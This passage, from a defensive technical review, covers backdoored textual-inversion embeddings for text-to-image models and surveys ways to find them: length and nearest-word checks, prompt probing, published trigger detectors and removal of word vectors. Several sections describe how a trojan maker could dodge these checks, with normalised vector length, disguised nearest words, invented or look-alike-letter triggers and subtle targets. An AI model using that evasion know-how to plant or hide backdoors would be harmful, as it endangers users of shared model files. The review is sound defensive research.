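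The length of a vector $v$ with $d$ numbers is $\lVert v\rVert=\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_d^2}$. An embedding much longer than the vectors for ordinary words is not necessarily suspicious, because harmless embeddings can be that long too. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) reports that the lengths for ordinary words in CLIP's dictionary fall in a narrow range centred around 0.25 to 0.45. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, report that ordinary textual inversion often produces vectors longer than 20. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a learned vector more than 50 times as long as that of the average descriptive word. The vectors grow because the training loss does not limit their length.

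A name trigger comes from ordinary textual inversion on the wrong pictures, so there is no reason to expect its length to stand out. With a companion-word trigger, there is at least an argument that it might. Each block of the text encoder rescales its input to a standard size, computes an update, and adds the update to the original vector. If the update has length at most $B$ and the vector has length $m>B$, the vector turns by an angle $\theta$ with

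$$\sin\theta\le\frac{B}{m}$$

A very long vector therefore hardly turns, and other words in the prompt have little effect on it. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21.33° per block for vectors from ordinary textual inversion, against 33.52° for vectors they trained at a normal length.

An embedding vector's length does not reliably show whether it is trojaned. A companion word has to change what the placeholder does, which might be easier with a shorter vector. But the encoder can also combine the two words at a later position, such as the end of the prompt, without changing the direction of the placeholder's own vector much.

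A careful maker can also control the embedding's length. Kim and colleagues propose a training method that fixes the length at the dictionary average and adjusts only the direction. Nobody seems to have combined this method with a trigger, but if that works, the resulting embedding would pass any length check.

Shrinking an overlong vector can make images look less like the subject. In an experiment without triggers, the researchers rescaled ordinary embeddings for Stable Diffusion XL to normal length. The prompt-following score rose from 0.292 to 0.466, but likeness to the subject fell from 0.561 to 0.243. These scores come from models other than CLIP, so they cannot be compared with CLIP scores.

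### The nearest dictionary words

The other check is to list the dictionary words closest to the embedding. Closeness should be measured by cosine similarity, because it ignores vector length. For the word "apple", Kim and colleagues found that the nearest words by cosine similarity were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg", while the nearest by straight-line distance were fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews". Straight-line distance is even less helpful for a long vector. If the embedding has length 20 and every word has length 0.4, all the words are between 19.6 and 20.4 away from it.

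Generating one picture from the embedding's name is a more reliable way to check for a name trigger than listing the embedding's nearest words. The list could also reveal a mismatch, such as a file called "beautiful car" whose nearest words are "dog" and "puppy".

A companion-word trigger is harder to spot this way because the vector has to encode the theme and the target together, and the file does not store the trigger word. "Teapot" might appear near an Eiffel Tower embedding, but there is no particular reason to expect it, and "fire" is even less likely.

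Even harmless embeddings often have meaningless neighbours. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, a 2023 paper on recovering prompts from images, notes that learned vectors typically lie far from those of dictionary words and make no sense when read as language. Kim and colleagues show a learned embedding for a cat drifting away from "cat" and "kitten".

Sensible neighbours are not proof of innocence either. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained rows of vectors to make the language model GPT-2 perform one task while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text. They added a penalty for distance from that text to the usual loss:

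$$\ell'(p)=\ell(p)+\gamma\,\text{dist}(p,p_d)$$

Here $p$ is the learned prompt, $p_d$ is the text it should resemble, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. On four of five classification tasks, the words nearest to $p$ overlapped with $p_d$ by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 2% in relative terms.

A trojan maker could add the same penalty. But it worked much less well with only four vectors, where accurate prompts had less than 60% overlap. Many embeddings have about four vectors or fewer, and CLIP's encoder is not GPT-2, so it is unclear how easily a maker could disguise a trojan embedding.

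### Probing with prompts

Probing means generating pictures with the placeholder and a candidate word, and looking for something that doesn't belong. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Generate a few pictures from "a photo of S*" to see whether the embedding produces its advertised theme. This also exposes a name trigger.
2. Add one candidate word at a time, as in "a photo of S* on fire", and generate at least two pictures with different random seeds.
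3. Repeat any suspicious prompt with an ordinary noun in place of the placeholder, such as "a photo of a tower on fire", keeping the seeds and settings the same.
4. If only the placeholder gives the strange result, generate more pictures and check whether the same foreign object keeps coming back.

The control in step 3 is necessary because prompts often fail for reasons other than a hidden trigger, as the ratings of ordinary embeddings showed. If the prompt fails in the same way with the noun, the base model is the likely cause.

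Embeddings without a trigger also tend to suppress other words in the prompt, so an ordinary noun is an imperfect control. Kim and colleagues give the example of a painting in which a dog learned by an embedding should be wearing a Santa hat, but the hat and the background may be missing. A missing hat is therefore weak evidence of a trigger, while a teapot in place of the dog is strong evidence. In doubtful cases, it would help to try the same prompt with a trusted embedding from another maker.

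A search that produces tens of thousands of pictures needs a score to pick out the odd ones, and likeness to the theme is a natural choice. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with trigger words in the prompt, the ordinary embeddings of Wu and colleagues averaged between 0.67 and 0.93, and the trojaned ones between 0.47 and 0.55. A cut-off of about 0.6 would have separated those averages. It would have worked less well on the original latent diffusion model, where one ordinary embedding averaged only 0.575. Words such as "map" or "logo" can also change a picture drastically without any trigger, so someone still has to check the pictures that the score picks out.

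### How many pictures are enough

If a trigger fires in a share $p$ of images, and each image uses a fresh random seed, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Firing rate | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images | 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 99.96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 96% |

Two pictures per word are enough to catch a reliable trigger but will usually miss a weak one. The published rates for companion-word triggers are protection success rates, so the triggers could fire less often than those rates.

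If a test of $n$ images produces zero hits, solving the same formula, $(1-p)^n=0.05$, for $p$ gives the highest firing rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. For larger $n$, this is roughly $3/n$, so the rate is probably below 10% after zero hits in 30 images and below 3% after zero in 100. The approximation fails for very small $n$. With two images, the exact limit is 78%. These limits apply only to the word tested.

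Testing every token in CLIP's dictionary is slow but feasible. The dictionary has a little over 49,000 tokens, so at two images per token and an assumed two seconds per image, the sweep takes about 55 hours. Testing every phrase this way is impractical because there are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, which would take roughly 300 years at the same speed.

False alarms also add work. If 1% of the roughly 98,000 images look odd for innocent reasons, someone has to review nearly a thousand images. Reviewing only the words for which both images look odd would shorten the list but catch fewer triggers. If a trigger fires half the time, this rule would catch it in only 25% of cases, compared with 75% when one odd image is enough.

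### Narrowing the search

The triggers that Wu and colleagues trained were fairly insensitive to the prompt's wording. The researchers wanted this so that a forbidden word would stay blocked if someone moved it within the prompt. It also makes hidden triggers easier to find.

The trigger's position in the prompt made hardly any difference. The researchers had trained the trigger "on fire" in prompts such as "a photo of on fire S*", where it comes directly before the placeholder. The protection success rate was still 100% with the trigger at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, and 99% with the garbled "a depiction of on fire a S*". Testing each candidate word in one prompt is therefore probably enough.

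Part of a trigger phrase can also be enough to activate it. The prompt "Fire, S*" reached 99.5%, although training had used the whole phrase "on fire". A sweep of single words may therefore catch many phrases and reduce the need to test billions of word pairs. But this is one result for one phrase, and "fire" carries nearly all of its meaning. It is unclear whether "birthday" alone would activate a trigger trained on "birthday cake".

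These figures also have some problems. The 2023 preprint by Wu and colleagues states that they come from 100 images per prompt, so 99.5% is presumably an average over raters. The two versions name different base models, so it is unclear which model produced the figures. Neither version gives the rate for an ordinary embedding on the same odd prompts, and some of the mismatches may be unrelated to the trigger.

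Synonyms of a trigger word can also activate the hidden behavior. Wu and colleagues trained an embedding with a single trigger word, then tested it with synonyms absent from its training. As the cosine similarity between synonym and trigger rose from 0.66 to 0.76, both the protection success rate and the likeness to the target image tended to rise, though some close synonyms failed to produce the target.

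The researchers measured this similarity after the text encoder had processed the whole prompt. Two prompts that differ in one word are already similar, so 0.66 here is not comparable with 0.66 between two raw word vectors. Anyone who wants to group candidate words by these numbers has to run the prompts through the encoder first.

Grouping could save a lot of time. If 2,000 well-chosen words covered most everyday meanings, generating five images for each would take under six hours at two seconds an image. Nobody has tested how many words such a list would need.

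The best words to test first are those the downloader plans to use, since a trigger that never appears in a prompt does no harm. Testing two hundred words with five images each takes about half an hour. The next things to test are any sample prompts on the download page, which a malicious maker could write to contain the trigger, and then words for violence, nudity and crime, which a protective maker is likely to have blocked.

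Because position matters so little, it may also be possible to test several candidate words at once. Putting ten in each prompt would cut the 55-hour sweep to about five and a half hours, and repeatedly halving a suspicious group would isolate the trigger. However, this shortcut is untested, and ten unrelated words produce a confusing picture and might weaken the trigger.

### What probing misses

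Testing is most likely to miss triggers that are rare or invented words. A made-up trigger such as "vorplimex" has no synonyms that could reveal it, and the tokenizer would split it into several pieces, so a sweep of single tokens might never activate it. A downloader is unlikely to type such a word by chance, but might well paste it in as part of a recommended prompt.

Look-alike letters create a similar problem. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on text encoders in which the trigger is a letter from another alphabet that looks like an ordinary one. The prompt looks normal to a person, but the tokenizer turns the altered word into quite different vectors. It is unknown whether this works in an embedding. Retyping a copied prompt by hand would remove such letters. Ordinary misspellings matter less for the search because they often set off the same trigger as the correct word.

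A maker could also try to train a trigger that fires only when two words appear together, by including each word alone among the harmless prompts. Single-word probing would miss such a trigger. The formula allows such training, but the published experiments do not include it, and a single vector may not have enough capacity to learn the distinction reliably.

Finally, the target may be less conspicuous than a teapot. If the trigger adds a small logo to the theme or slightly changes a person's face, likeness to the theme could stay high enough that an automatic search would miss the image. Someone comparing it closely with the control might still notice the change.

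## Automatic detectors that watch image generation

Probing only works if a person spots the odd picture or a similarity score flags it. Since 2024, researchers have also published programs that look for traces of a trigger in the model's internal calculations or in a small batch of its pictures. Most are meant for a company that has downloaded a complete text-to-image model and wants to block dangerous prompts. These programs check prompts rather than files, so a trojaned embedding will pass every check until someone types the trigger.

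Four detectors have detailed published results. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) compares the attention maps of the words in a prompt. *UFID* (Guan, Hu et al., 2024) compares pictures from several variations of the prompt. NaviT2I, from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li et al., 2025), measures how much each word affects the first denoising step. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) checks how much the model's noise estimate jumps between steps.

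The tests draw on a small set of attacks:

| Attack | Where the trigger sits | What it changes | Detectors whose own papers test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Whole picture or style | T2IShield, UFID, NaviT2I |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network, through LoRA | Whole picture | All four |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | A patch of the picture | NaviT2I, Backdoor Sentinel |
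| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | One object | NaviT2I, Backdoor Sentinel |
| Personalisation attack of Huang and colleagues | New word vector or retrained model | One object | UFID, NaviT2I, Backdoor Sentinel |

Only the last attack can be stored in an embedding, but Backdoor Sentinel used that attack's DreamBooth version, which changes the model's weights instead. UFID and NaviT2I do not specify in their main texts which version they used. None of the four papers tests a companion-word trigger.

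### Attention maps that become alike

Cross-attention produces a map for every word in the prompt, showing how strongly each region of the picture draws on that word. With a clean prompt, the maps for "cat" and "road" normally highlight different regions. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the maps of all the words look alike, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. They argue that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own picture.

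T2IShield averages each word's map over 50 denoising steps and then applies one of two tests. The simpler one measures how far the maps lie from their mean:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\big\rVert_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, and $\bar{M}$ is the mean map. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A low $F$ means the maps are similar, and the detector raises an alarm when $F$ is below 2.5.

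The other test, covariance discriminant analysis, compresses each map to 20 numbers and calculates how these numbers vary together across the prompt. It then passes the logarithm of the resulting covariance matrix to a linear classifier. The researchers trained this classifier on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, then tested it on new prompts with different triggers. All the models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

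| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 8% |
| Frobenius norm | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 49% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 3% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 23% |

Precision is the share of alarms that come from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that raise an alarm. The last column, which is not in the paper, equals recall × (1/precision − 1), assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each attack.

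Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, far more than in normal use. If 10 of 1,000 prompts contained one, the covariance test, at the rates measured on VillanDiffusion, would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 230 clean prompts, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

The classification takes about 10 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, but it can start only after the model has generated the picture and its maps. T2IShield also needs access to the model's internals, which someone running Stable Diffusion at home has.

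The bigger problem is that the assimilation pattern may not occur with an embedding at all. Chew and colleagues drew the attention maps for a textual-inversion attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that used photographs of a Chow Chow to train a name trigger. Each word attended to the correct region, and the maps did not share a structure. In the same comparison, Rickrolling did produce assimilation. The researchers conclude that T2IShield is unsuitable for the textual-inversion attack.

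Their evidence is a handful of maps rather than a count over many prompts, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A trigger that replaces the whole picture has to override every other word in the prompt. The trigger "beautiful car" only has to put a dog where the car would be, and can leave the road unchanged. Zhai and colleagues make a similar argument about T2IShield and UFID, which both assume that the trigger decides the picture whatever the other words are. In their tests, both detectors did little better than guessing when the trigger changed only a patch or an object. *PEPPER* likewise concludes that existing defences do not generalise well across attacks.

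### Pictures that stay the same

UFID needs only the prompt and the finished pictures. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" to the prompt, generates a picture from each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. A clean prompt should give varied pictures, while a triggered one should keep producing the target. The score is

$$DS=\frac{\sum_{m<n}\cos\big(f(y_m),f(y_n)\big)}{M(M-1)}$$

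where $M$ is the number of pictures, $y_m$ is the $m$-th picture, and $f$ is an image encoder such as CLIP's. The sum counts each pair once, so $DS$ is half the average similarity. A score above a cut-off raises an alarm, and the user sets the cut-off from a small set of clean prompts.

Guan and colleagues support this idea with a proof, but only for models that start from noise alone, and the proof varies the input by adding more noise. For text prompts, they rely on experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

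UFID scored 0.94 to 0.96 on VillanDiffusion and 0.87 to 0.91 on Rickrolling. The personalisation attack was the hardest to detect, with scores of 0.82 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other. Precision for that attack was 76% and 73%, which implies false alarms on roughly 23% and 28% of clean prompts if the test sets were balanced. The researchers acknowledge that UFID works less well when the target pictures are as varied as ordinary ones.

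Four pictures per prompt gave a good balance of speed and accuracy. Zhai and colleagues measured 33 seconds per prompt for UFID on an RTX 3090 and 7.4 seconds for T2IShield, which generates one picture.

### The effect of each word on the first step

NaviT2I gives its answer before the model has drawn the picture. It works as follows:

1. Run the first denoising step with the full prompt and record the activations, the numbers that the network's layers produce.
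2. Replace one word with an empty token and run the same step again from the same noise. Do this for every word except common ones such as "a" and "of".
3. For each word, add up the average change in activation across the layers, then divide by the change in the text encoder's output.
4. Compare the largest result with the typical one.

If $V_k$ is the result for word $k$, the score is

$$S=\frac{\max(V)}{\text{mean}(V')}$$

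where $V'$ leaves out values at or above the 75th percentile. The detector raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds $\mu+1.2\sigma$, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the scores for clean prompts. If those scores follow a normal distribution, this cut-off flags about 11.5% of clean prompts. On one version of Rickrolling, the AUROC was 0.999 but the accuracy was only 91%. The detector ranked the prompts almost perfectly, so most of the errors must come from the cut-off.

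Zhai and colleagues use only the first step because the prompt has most of its influence early. In one experiment, they switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. The final picture followed the prompt used at the start, even when that prompt covered fewer of the steps.

NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 0.963 across eight attack settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a low of 0.855 on EvilEdit. A typical prompt in the test took about seven single steps and 1.2 seconds. Like T2IShield, NaviT2I needs access to the model's internals.

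### Jumps in the noise estimate

Backdoor Sentinel's detector, TNC-Detect, uses numbers that the model produces anyway. At every step $t$ the network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ in the unfinished picture, and the detector measures the change from one estimate to the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The idea is that a trigger pulls the picture away from the path it would normally take, which makes the estimate jump. To learn what is normal, the detector records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these changes over 500 clean prompts. It raises an alarm if any checked step exceeds

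$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the denoising steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 at those where they vary least. A cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would cause false alarms at the steadier steps. The detector checks roughly the first 60% of the steps and needed about eight steps on average to reach a decision. It needs a log of the noise estimates but not the model's weights.

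On Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy averaged 86% over five attacks, with an AUROC of 0.908. Accuracy was 96% on VillanDiffusion but only about 75% on EvilEdit and on the DreamBooth version of the personalisation attack. The main results do not include a separate false-alarm rate. If a test used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, a detector with 75% accuracy could raise false alarms on up to half of the clean ones.

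The 500 clean prompts have to use the same guidance scale (the setting for how closely the picture follows the prompt) as the prompts being tested, because detection became much worse when the scales differed. A home user who often changes this setting would need a separate set of reference numbers for each value.

### Three tests of the personalisation attack

Three of the papers test the personalisation attack, with very different results. The table gives the AUROC in each:

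| Detector | Test in UFID, version unclear | Test in NaviT2I, version unclear | Test in Backdoor Sentinel, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius norm | – | 0.630 | 0.564 |
| T2IShield, covariance | – | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| UFID | 0.82 and 0.81 | 0.640 | 0.714 |
| NaviT2I | – | 0.998 | 0.658 |
| TNC-Detect | – | – | 0.813 |

T2IShield does poorly in both tests, which fits the missing attention pattern. NaviT2I reaches 96% accuracy in its own test but only 53%, close to guessing, in the DreamBooth test. *Backdoor Sentinel* attributes the drop to the DreamBooth trigger disturbing the noise estimates mainly in the middle or later steps, while NaviT2I checks only the first.

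The choice of trigger may also matter. In NaviT2I's test, "\* car" produced a Chow Chow, while in the DreamBooth test the trigger replaced a dog with a toy dog. Replacing a car with a dog is a bigger change and probably easier to detect. Zhai and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the trigger had worked.

If the test used textual inversion, 0.998 would be the best published result for detecting a trigger in an embedding. But the trigger would still be a name trigger, which you could also find by generating a single picture from the name.

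### Would a companion-word trigger set off an alarm?

Nobody seems to have tested these detectors on a companion-word trigger, so their effectiveness has to be inferred from how they work. The main difficulty is that they look for a word with an unusually strong effect on the image, and the placeholder is designed to have one. They may flag every prompt that contains the placeholder, whether or not the companion word is present.

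NaviT2I could score a clean prompt as more suspicious than a triggered one, as an example with invented values shows. In the clean prompt "a photo of S\* in a park", suppose the values for "photo", S\* and "park" are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. Dividing the largest value by the mean of the other two, 0.25, gives a score of 4. In the triggered prompt "a photo of S\* on fire", the companion word "fire" matters too, so the values might be 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The mean of the other two is then 0.55, and the score is about 1.8. In longer prompts the two scores would be closer together.

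UFID has a similar weakness. An embedding of the Eiffel Tower should keep producing the tower when someone adds "Iron Man" to the prompt, so even clean pictures will be alike. When Wu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, clean pictures resembled the tower more closely than triggered pictures resembled the teapot. Their scores compare generated pictures with training pictures, not with each other, but nothing in them suggests that the teapots would be more alike than the towers.

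There is less reason to expect T2IShield to fail here than with a name trigger. Wu and colleagues trained the trigger on complete target pictures, and it worked even in garbled prompts. It may override the other words, as VillanDiffusion does, and make their attention maps alike. But a harmless embedding that suppresses the rest of the prompt could have the same effect. Checking this would require comparing the maps from clean and triggered prompts, and Chew and colleagues drew maps only for name triggers.

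TNC-Detect seems the least likely of these detectors to work on embeddings, because all of the attacks in its tests change the denoising network or add weights to it, whereas an embedding leaves the network unchanged. If the text encoder turns "S\* on fire" into a code for a teapot, an unmodified network may draw a teapot without any jump in its noise estimates. The paper does not include a test on Rickrolling, which would have been informative because that attack also leaves the denoising network unchanged.

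Calibrating the detectors on clean prompts that contain the placeholder should reduce the false alarms. This is easy for TNC-Detect, UFID and NaviT2I, which learn only from clean prompts. T2IShield's covariance test also needs examples of triggered prompts, which the downloader doesn't have.

A modified version of NaviT2I looks more promising. It would measure only the ordinary words in the prompt, first with the placeholder and then with a plain noun in its place. If "fire" has a much larger effect next to S\* than next to "tower", it may be a trigger. A 50-step picture takes two seconds, so one step takes about 0.04 seconds. Running one step for each of 49,000 tokens beside the placeholder, and another beside the noun, would take 98,000 steps, or a little over an hour. The user would then generate pictures only for the highest-scoring words. This method is untested, and the DreamBooth result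 suggests that the first step may not be enough.

### Newer detectors

More recent detectors do not fill the gap. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used 30 backdoored models, six for each of five attacks. Some of the triggers are grammatical patterns, such as a fixed sequence of nouns, verbs and prepositions. A search through single words would never find such a trigger, although it is unclear whether an embedding could hold one.

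*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) scales cross-attention to detect prompts that contain a trigger. It assumes the attacker has released a compromised model, and the defender has a small set of clean prompts and full access to the model.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers newer base models, including Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. It covers five attacks (BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling, MasqLoRA and STEBA), none of which is a textual-inversion embedding. It also measures how often a detector identifies every trigger word in a prompt, which would be useful for companion-word triggers.

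The approach in *BlackMirror* (2026) may suit embeddings better. It looks for differences between what the prompt asks for and what the picture shows, which would include a teapot in place of a burning tower. The program would have to know what S\* stands for, but the downloader could supply a description such as "the Eiffel Tower". The triggers in the paper's tests include an accented letter and, in VillanDiffusion models, the words "kitty" and "latte".

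### What to do about an alarm

A company can simply reject a suspicious prompt, but for someone at home, rejecting it avoids only one picture and leaves the trigger in the file. With false-alarm rates this high, one alarm is a poor reason to delete an embedding. It is better to generate the picture, if the target is unlikely to be distressing, and run the same prompt with an ordinary noun as a control.

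If the strange result appears only with the placeholder, the next step is to find the word responsible. T2IShield searches for it by splitting the prompt in half, generating a picture from each half as needed, and continuing with a half that reproduces the original picture. Wang and colleagues report that this search has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.4% on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

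Halving the prompt is likely to fail with a companion-word trigger. The split can separate "a photo of S\*" from "on fire", and neither half produces the teapot on its own, so the search would dismiss the alarm as false. With a clean prompt, the search could make the opposite mistake by tracing the tower to S\* and reporting the placeholder as the trigger.

The user can look for the trigger by removing every word except the placeholder from the prompt, one at a time, with the same random seed and the other words left in place. If the tower comes back when "fire" is removed, "fire" is probably the trigger. A prompt with six other words needs six pictures, plus a few more with different seeds to confirm the result. If the prompt contains two synonyms of the trigger, removing only one may not bring the tower back, so related words are best removed together.

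Once the user has confirmed a trigger, the safest choice is to discard the file, because a single embedding can hold several triggers. Keeping it and avoiding the known trigger word is reasonable only when the embedding is hard to replace and the user can check every picture.

T2IShield and *Backdoor Sentinel* both include methods for removing a trigger from a model, but these would alter base-model weights that don't need repair and leave the embedding unchanged. They can also fail on the kind of attack they are meant for. The editing method that reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 1% in T2IShield's tests only reduced it from 93% to 82% on the DreamBooth attack in *Backdoor Sentinel*.

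## Removing word vectors

A repair has to change the embedding itself, and the simplest change is to delete part of it. The user copies a file that has several word vectors, deletes one vector from the copy and loads the rest under a new placeholder. If S\* filled three positions in the prompt, the new placeholder fills two, and the text encoder computes a new conditioning code from the shorter sequence. This takes seconds and doesn't change the base model. The user hopes that the trigger depends on the deleted vector more than the theme does.

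Removing vectors can't work on an embedding that has only one, because nothing would be left. It is also pointless against a name trigger, since such an embedding has no benign theme to preserve. With $n$ vectors there are $2^n-2$ ways to keep some but not all of them, which is two for a pair, six for three vectors and 1,022 for ten.

### The removal test

The only published test on trojaned embeddings seems to be by Wu and colleagues. They took one embedding with two vectors and one with three, left out each vector in turn, and scored the results. They didn't try cutting three vectors down to one.

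| Embedding | Likeness to theme, clean prompts | Fit to text, clean prompts | Likeness to theme, triggered prompts | Fit to text, triggered prompts | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vectors, first kept | 0.5692 | 0.2784 | 0.5098 | 0.2907 | 94% |
| Two vectors, second kept | 0.5327 | 0.2898 | 0.5476 | 0.2773 | 91% |
| Three vectors, first and second kept | 0.5222 | 0.2753 | 0.5645 | 0.2827 | 97% |
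| Three vectors, first and third kept | 0.5347 | 0.2685 | 0.5254 | 0.2412 | 99% |
| Three vectors, second and third kept | 0.5410 | 0.2568 | 0.5268 | 0.2284 | 98% |
| *Uncut single vector, trojaned, LDM* | 0.6240 | 0.2694 | 0.5283 | 0.2059 | 99% |
| *Uncut single vector, ordinary, LDM* | 0.6468 | 0.2792 | 0.7753 | 0.2531 | 3% |

The last two rows come from a different experiment, the Eiffel Tower embeddings on the original latent diffusion model (LDM). They are only a rough comparison, but the best available, because the researchers give no scores for the two- and three-vector embeddings before any vectors were removed. The NDSS paper doesn't name the base model for this test. The 2023 preprint has the same five rows and names Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its base model, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

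Compared with the uncut trojaned vector, likeness to the theme falls by 0.055 in the mildest case, which keeps the first of two vectors, and by 0.102 in the worst, which keeps the first two of three. The true loss is probably larger, because extra vectors improved likeness on LDM, so the three-vector embedding probably started above 0.624.

A drop of 0.1 is significant here because even unrelated pictures score high, between 0.495 and 0.541 on LDM. Four of the five cut embeddings score within that range for likeness to their own theme, so by this measure their pictures resemble it about as much as unrelated pictures do. The researchers describe the fidelity of the theme as destroyed, and their sample pictures are consistent with that.

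The text scores on clean prompts are higher than the uncut trojaned vector's in three of the five rows, but this isn't a gain in editability because the theme is gone.

The test also lacks a control in which a vector is removed from an ordinary embedding. That would presumably damage the ordinary embedding's theme too, so damage after a removal is not evidence that the file hid a trigger.

### Why cutting does so much damage

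Having few vectors isn't the problem in itself. In *BRAT*, Baker (2024) trained embeddings with one, two and four vectors on 30 subjects, such as dogs, toys and cans. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its usual text encoder, likeness to the source pictures was 0.780 with one vector, 0.770 with two and 0.805 with four. Fit to the prompt was 0.203, 0.217 and 0.210. Baker concludes that extra vectors improve likeness at the expense of fit to the prompt. His results for subjects show this with a different text encoder, but with the usual one, extra vectors slightly improved the fit to the prompt.

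A vector that has learned to do the whole job alone can evidently do it well. The vector left over after a cut has learned something else, which is to produce the theme together with its neighbours. Training adjusts all the vectors at once. If $L_{theme}$ and $L_{trigger}$ are the two parts of the loss and $\eta$ is the step size, every step changes every vector $v_j$ as follows:

$$v_j\leftarrow v_j-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{theme}}{\partial v_j}+\lambda\frac{\partial L_{trigger}}{\partial v_j}\right)$$

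Every vector learns from both the theme pictures and the target. The faster training shortcut has the same effect over many steps.

Wu and colleagues removed each of the three vectors in turn and looked at what went missing. The first seemed to carry shape, the second mainly colour, pattern and texture, and the third the background. This is a hypothesis based on sample pictures from triggered prompts. They also attribute the shape to the theme but the background to the target, although the trigger was active in all of these pictures.

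If the division is real, it explains why removing vectors can't separate the trigger from the theme. A tower and a teapot both need a shape, a colour and a background, so deleting the "shape" vector would remove the shape from both.

Researchers can train vectors to have separate functions, but only by adding constraints that separate them. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) ties each learned token to chosen layers of the denoising network and chosen stages of denoising. Its token for the object acts only on the coarse layers and in two of the four stages, and an extra loss term pulls that token towards the CLIP vector for the object's class. Dropping a token from such a set might remove one attribute fairly cleanly. Ordinary textual inversion has no such constraint. Baker's method penalizes the squared cosine between its vectors, which pushes them towards right angles, but it doesn't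 assign any of them a specific function.

One variant of ordinary textual inversion might tolerate removing vectors better. Gal and colleagues tried a progressive scheme that starts with one vector, adds a second at step 2,000, and adds a third at step 4,000. The first vector is initially trained to work alone, although later training keeps changing it. A downloader usually can't tell whether an embedding was trained this way, and nobody seems to have tested removal on such a file.

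### Two readings of the test

Wu and colleagues conclude that removing word vectors does not break the trigger. In their sample pictures, triggered prompts still produced the target image after a removal. They also cite the protection success rate, which stayed between 91% and 99%.

The samples show that the trigger can still fire, but the paper doesn't report the share of pictures in which it did. The PSR adds little here, because if removing word vectors has wiped out the tower, a picture of some other burning object may well count as a mismatch for "a photo of S\* on fire", and the PSR will then be high whether or not a teapot appears.

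The text scores suggest instead that the cut did weaken the trigger, at least in some rows. When the uncut trojaned vector is used with its trigger, the teapot replaces the fire and the text score is only 0.206. After a cut, the score is between 0.277 and 0.291 in three of the five rows, which is higher than for any of the four ordinary embeddings on LDM (0.253 to 0.269). Pictures that fit "on fire" this well probably show fire. The researchers similarly say that a cut embedding can produce pictures that match the forbidden word closely but lack the theme.

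A rough calculation shows how far apart the rows are. Suppose that a share $s$ of the triggered pictures show the target and score 0.206 on average, while the rest follow the prompt and score $f$. The average text score is then

$$T=0.206\,s+f\,(1-s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{f-T}{f-0.206}$$

With $f=0.253$, the ordinary embedding's score, the trigger would have fired in about 25% of the pictures when the first and third vectors remained, and in about 52% when the second and third remained. For the other three rows the formula gives a negative share, which means that $f$ is too low. With $f=0.291$, the highest score in the test, the estimates for the same two cuts rise to about 58% and 73%, and those for the other three rows are between 0% and 16%.

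I would not put much weight on these percentages. They are based on the assumptions that the base model and trigger word are the same as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and that a picture shows either the target or what the prompt asked for. A picture could show both, since a burning teapot would fit the text "on fire" quite well and still mean the trigger had fired.

A score for likeness to the target would have helped a lot in choosing between the two readings, but the researchers don't report one here, as they do in most of their other experiments. The second reading seems better for the three rows with high text scores, and the first for the two embeddings that kept the third vector. The trigger may have been mostly in the third vector, but this is only one trained embedding, and another training run could distribute the trigger differently.

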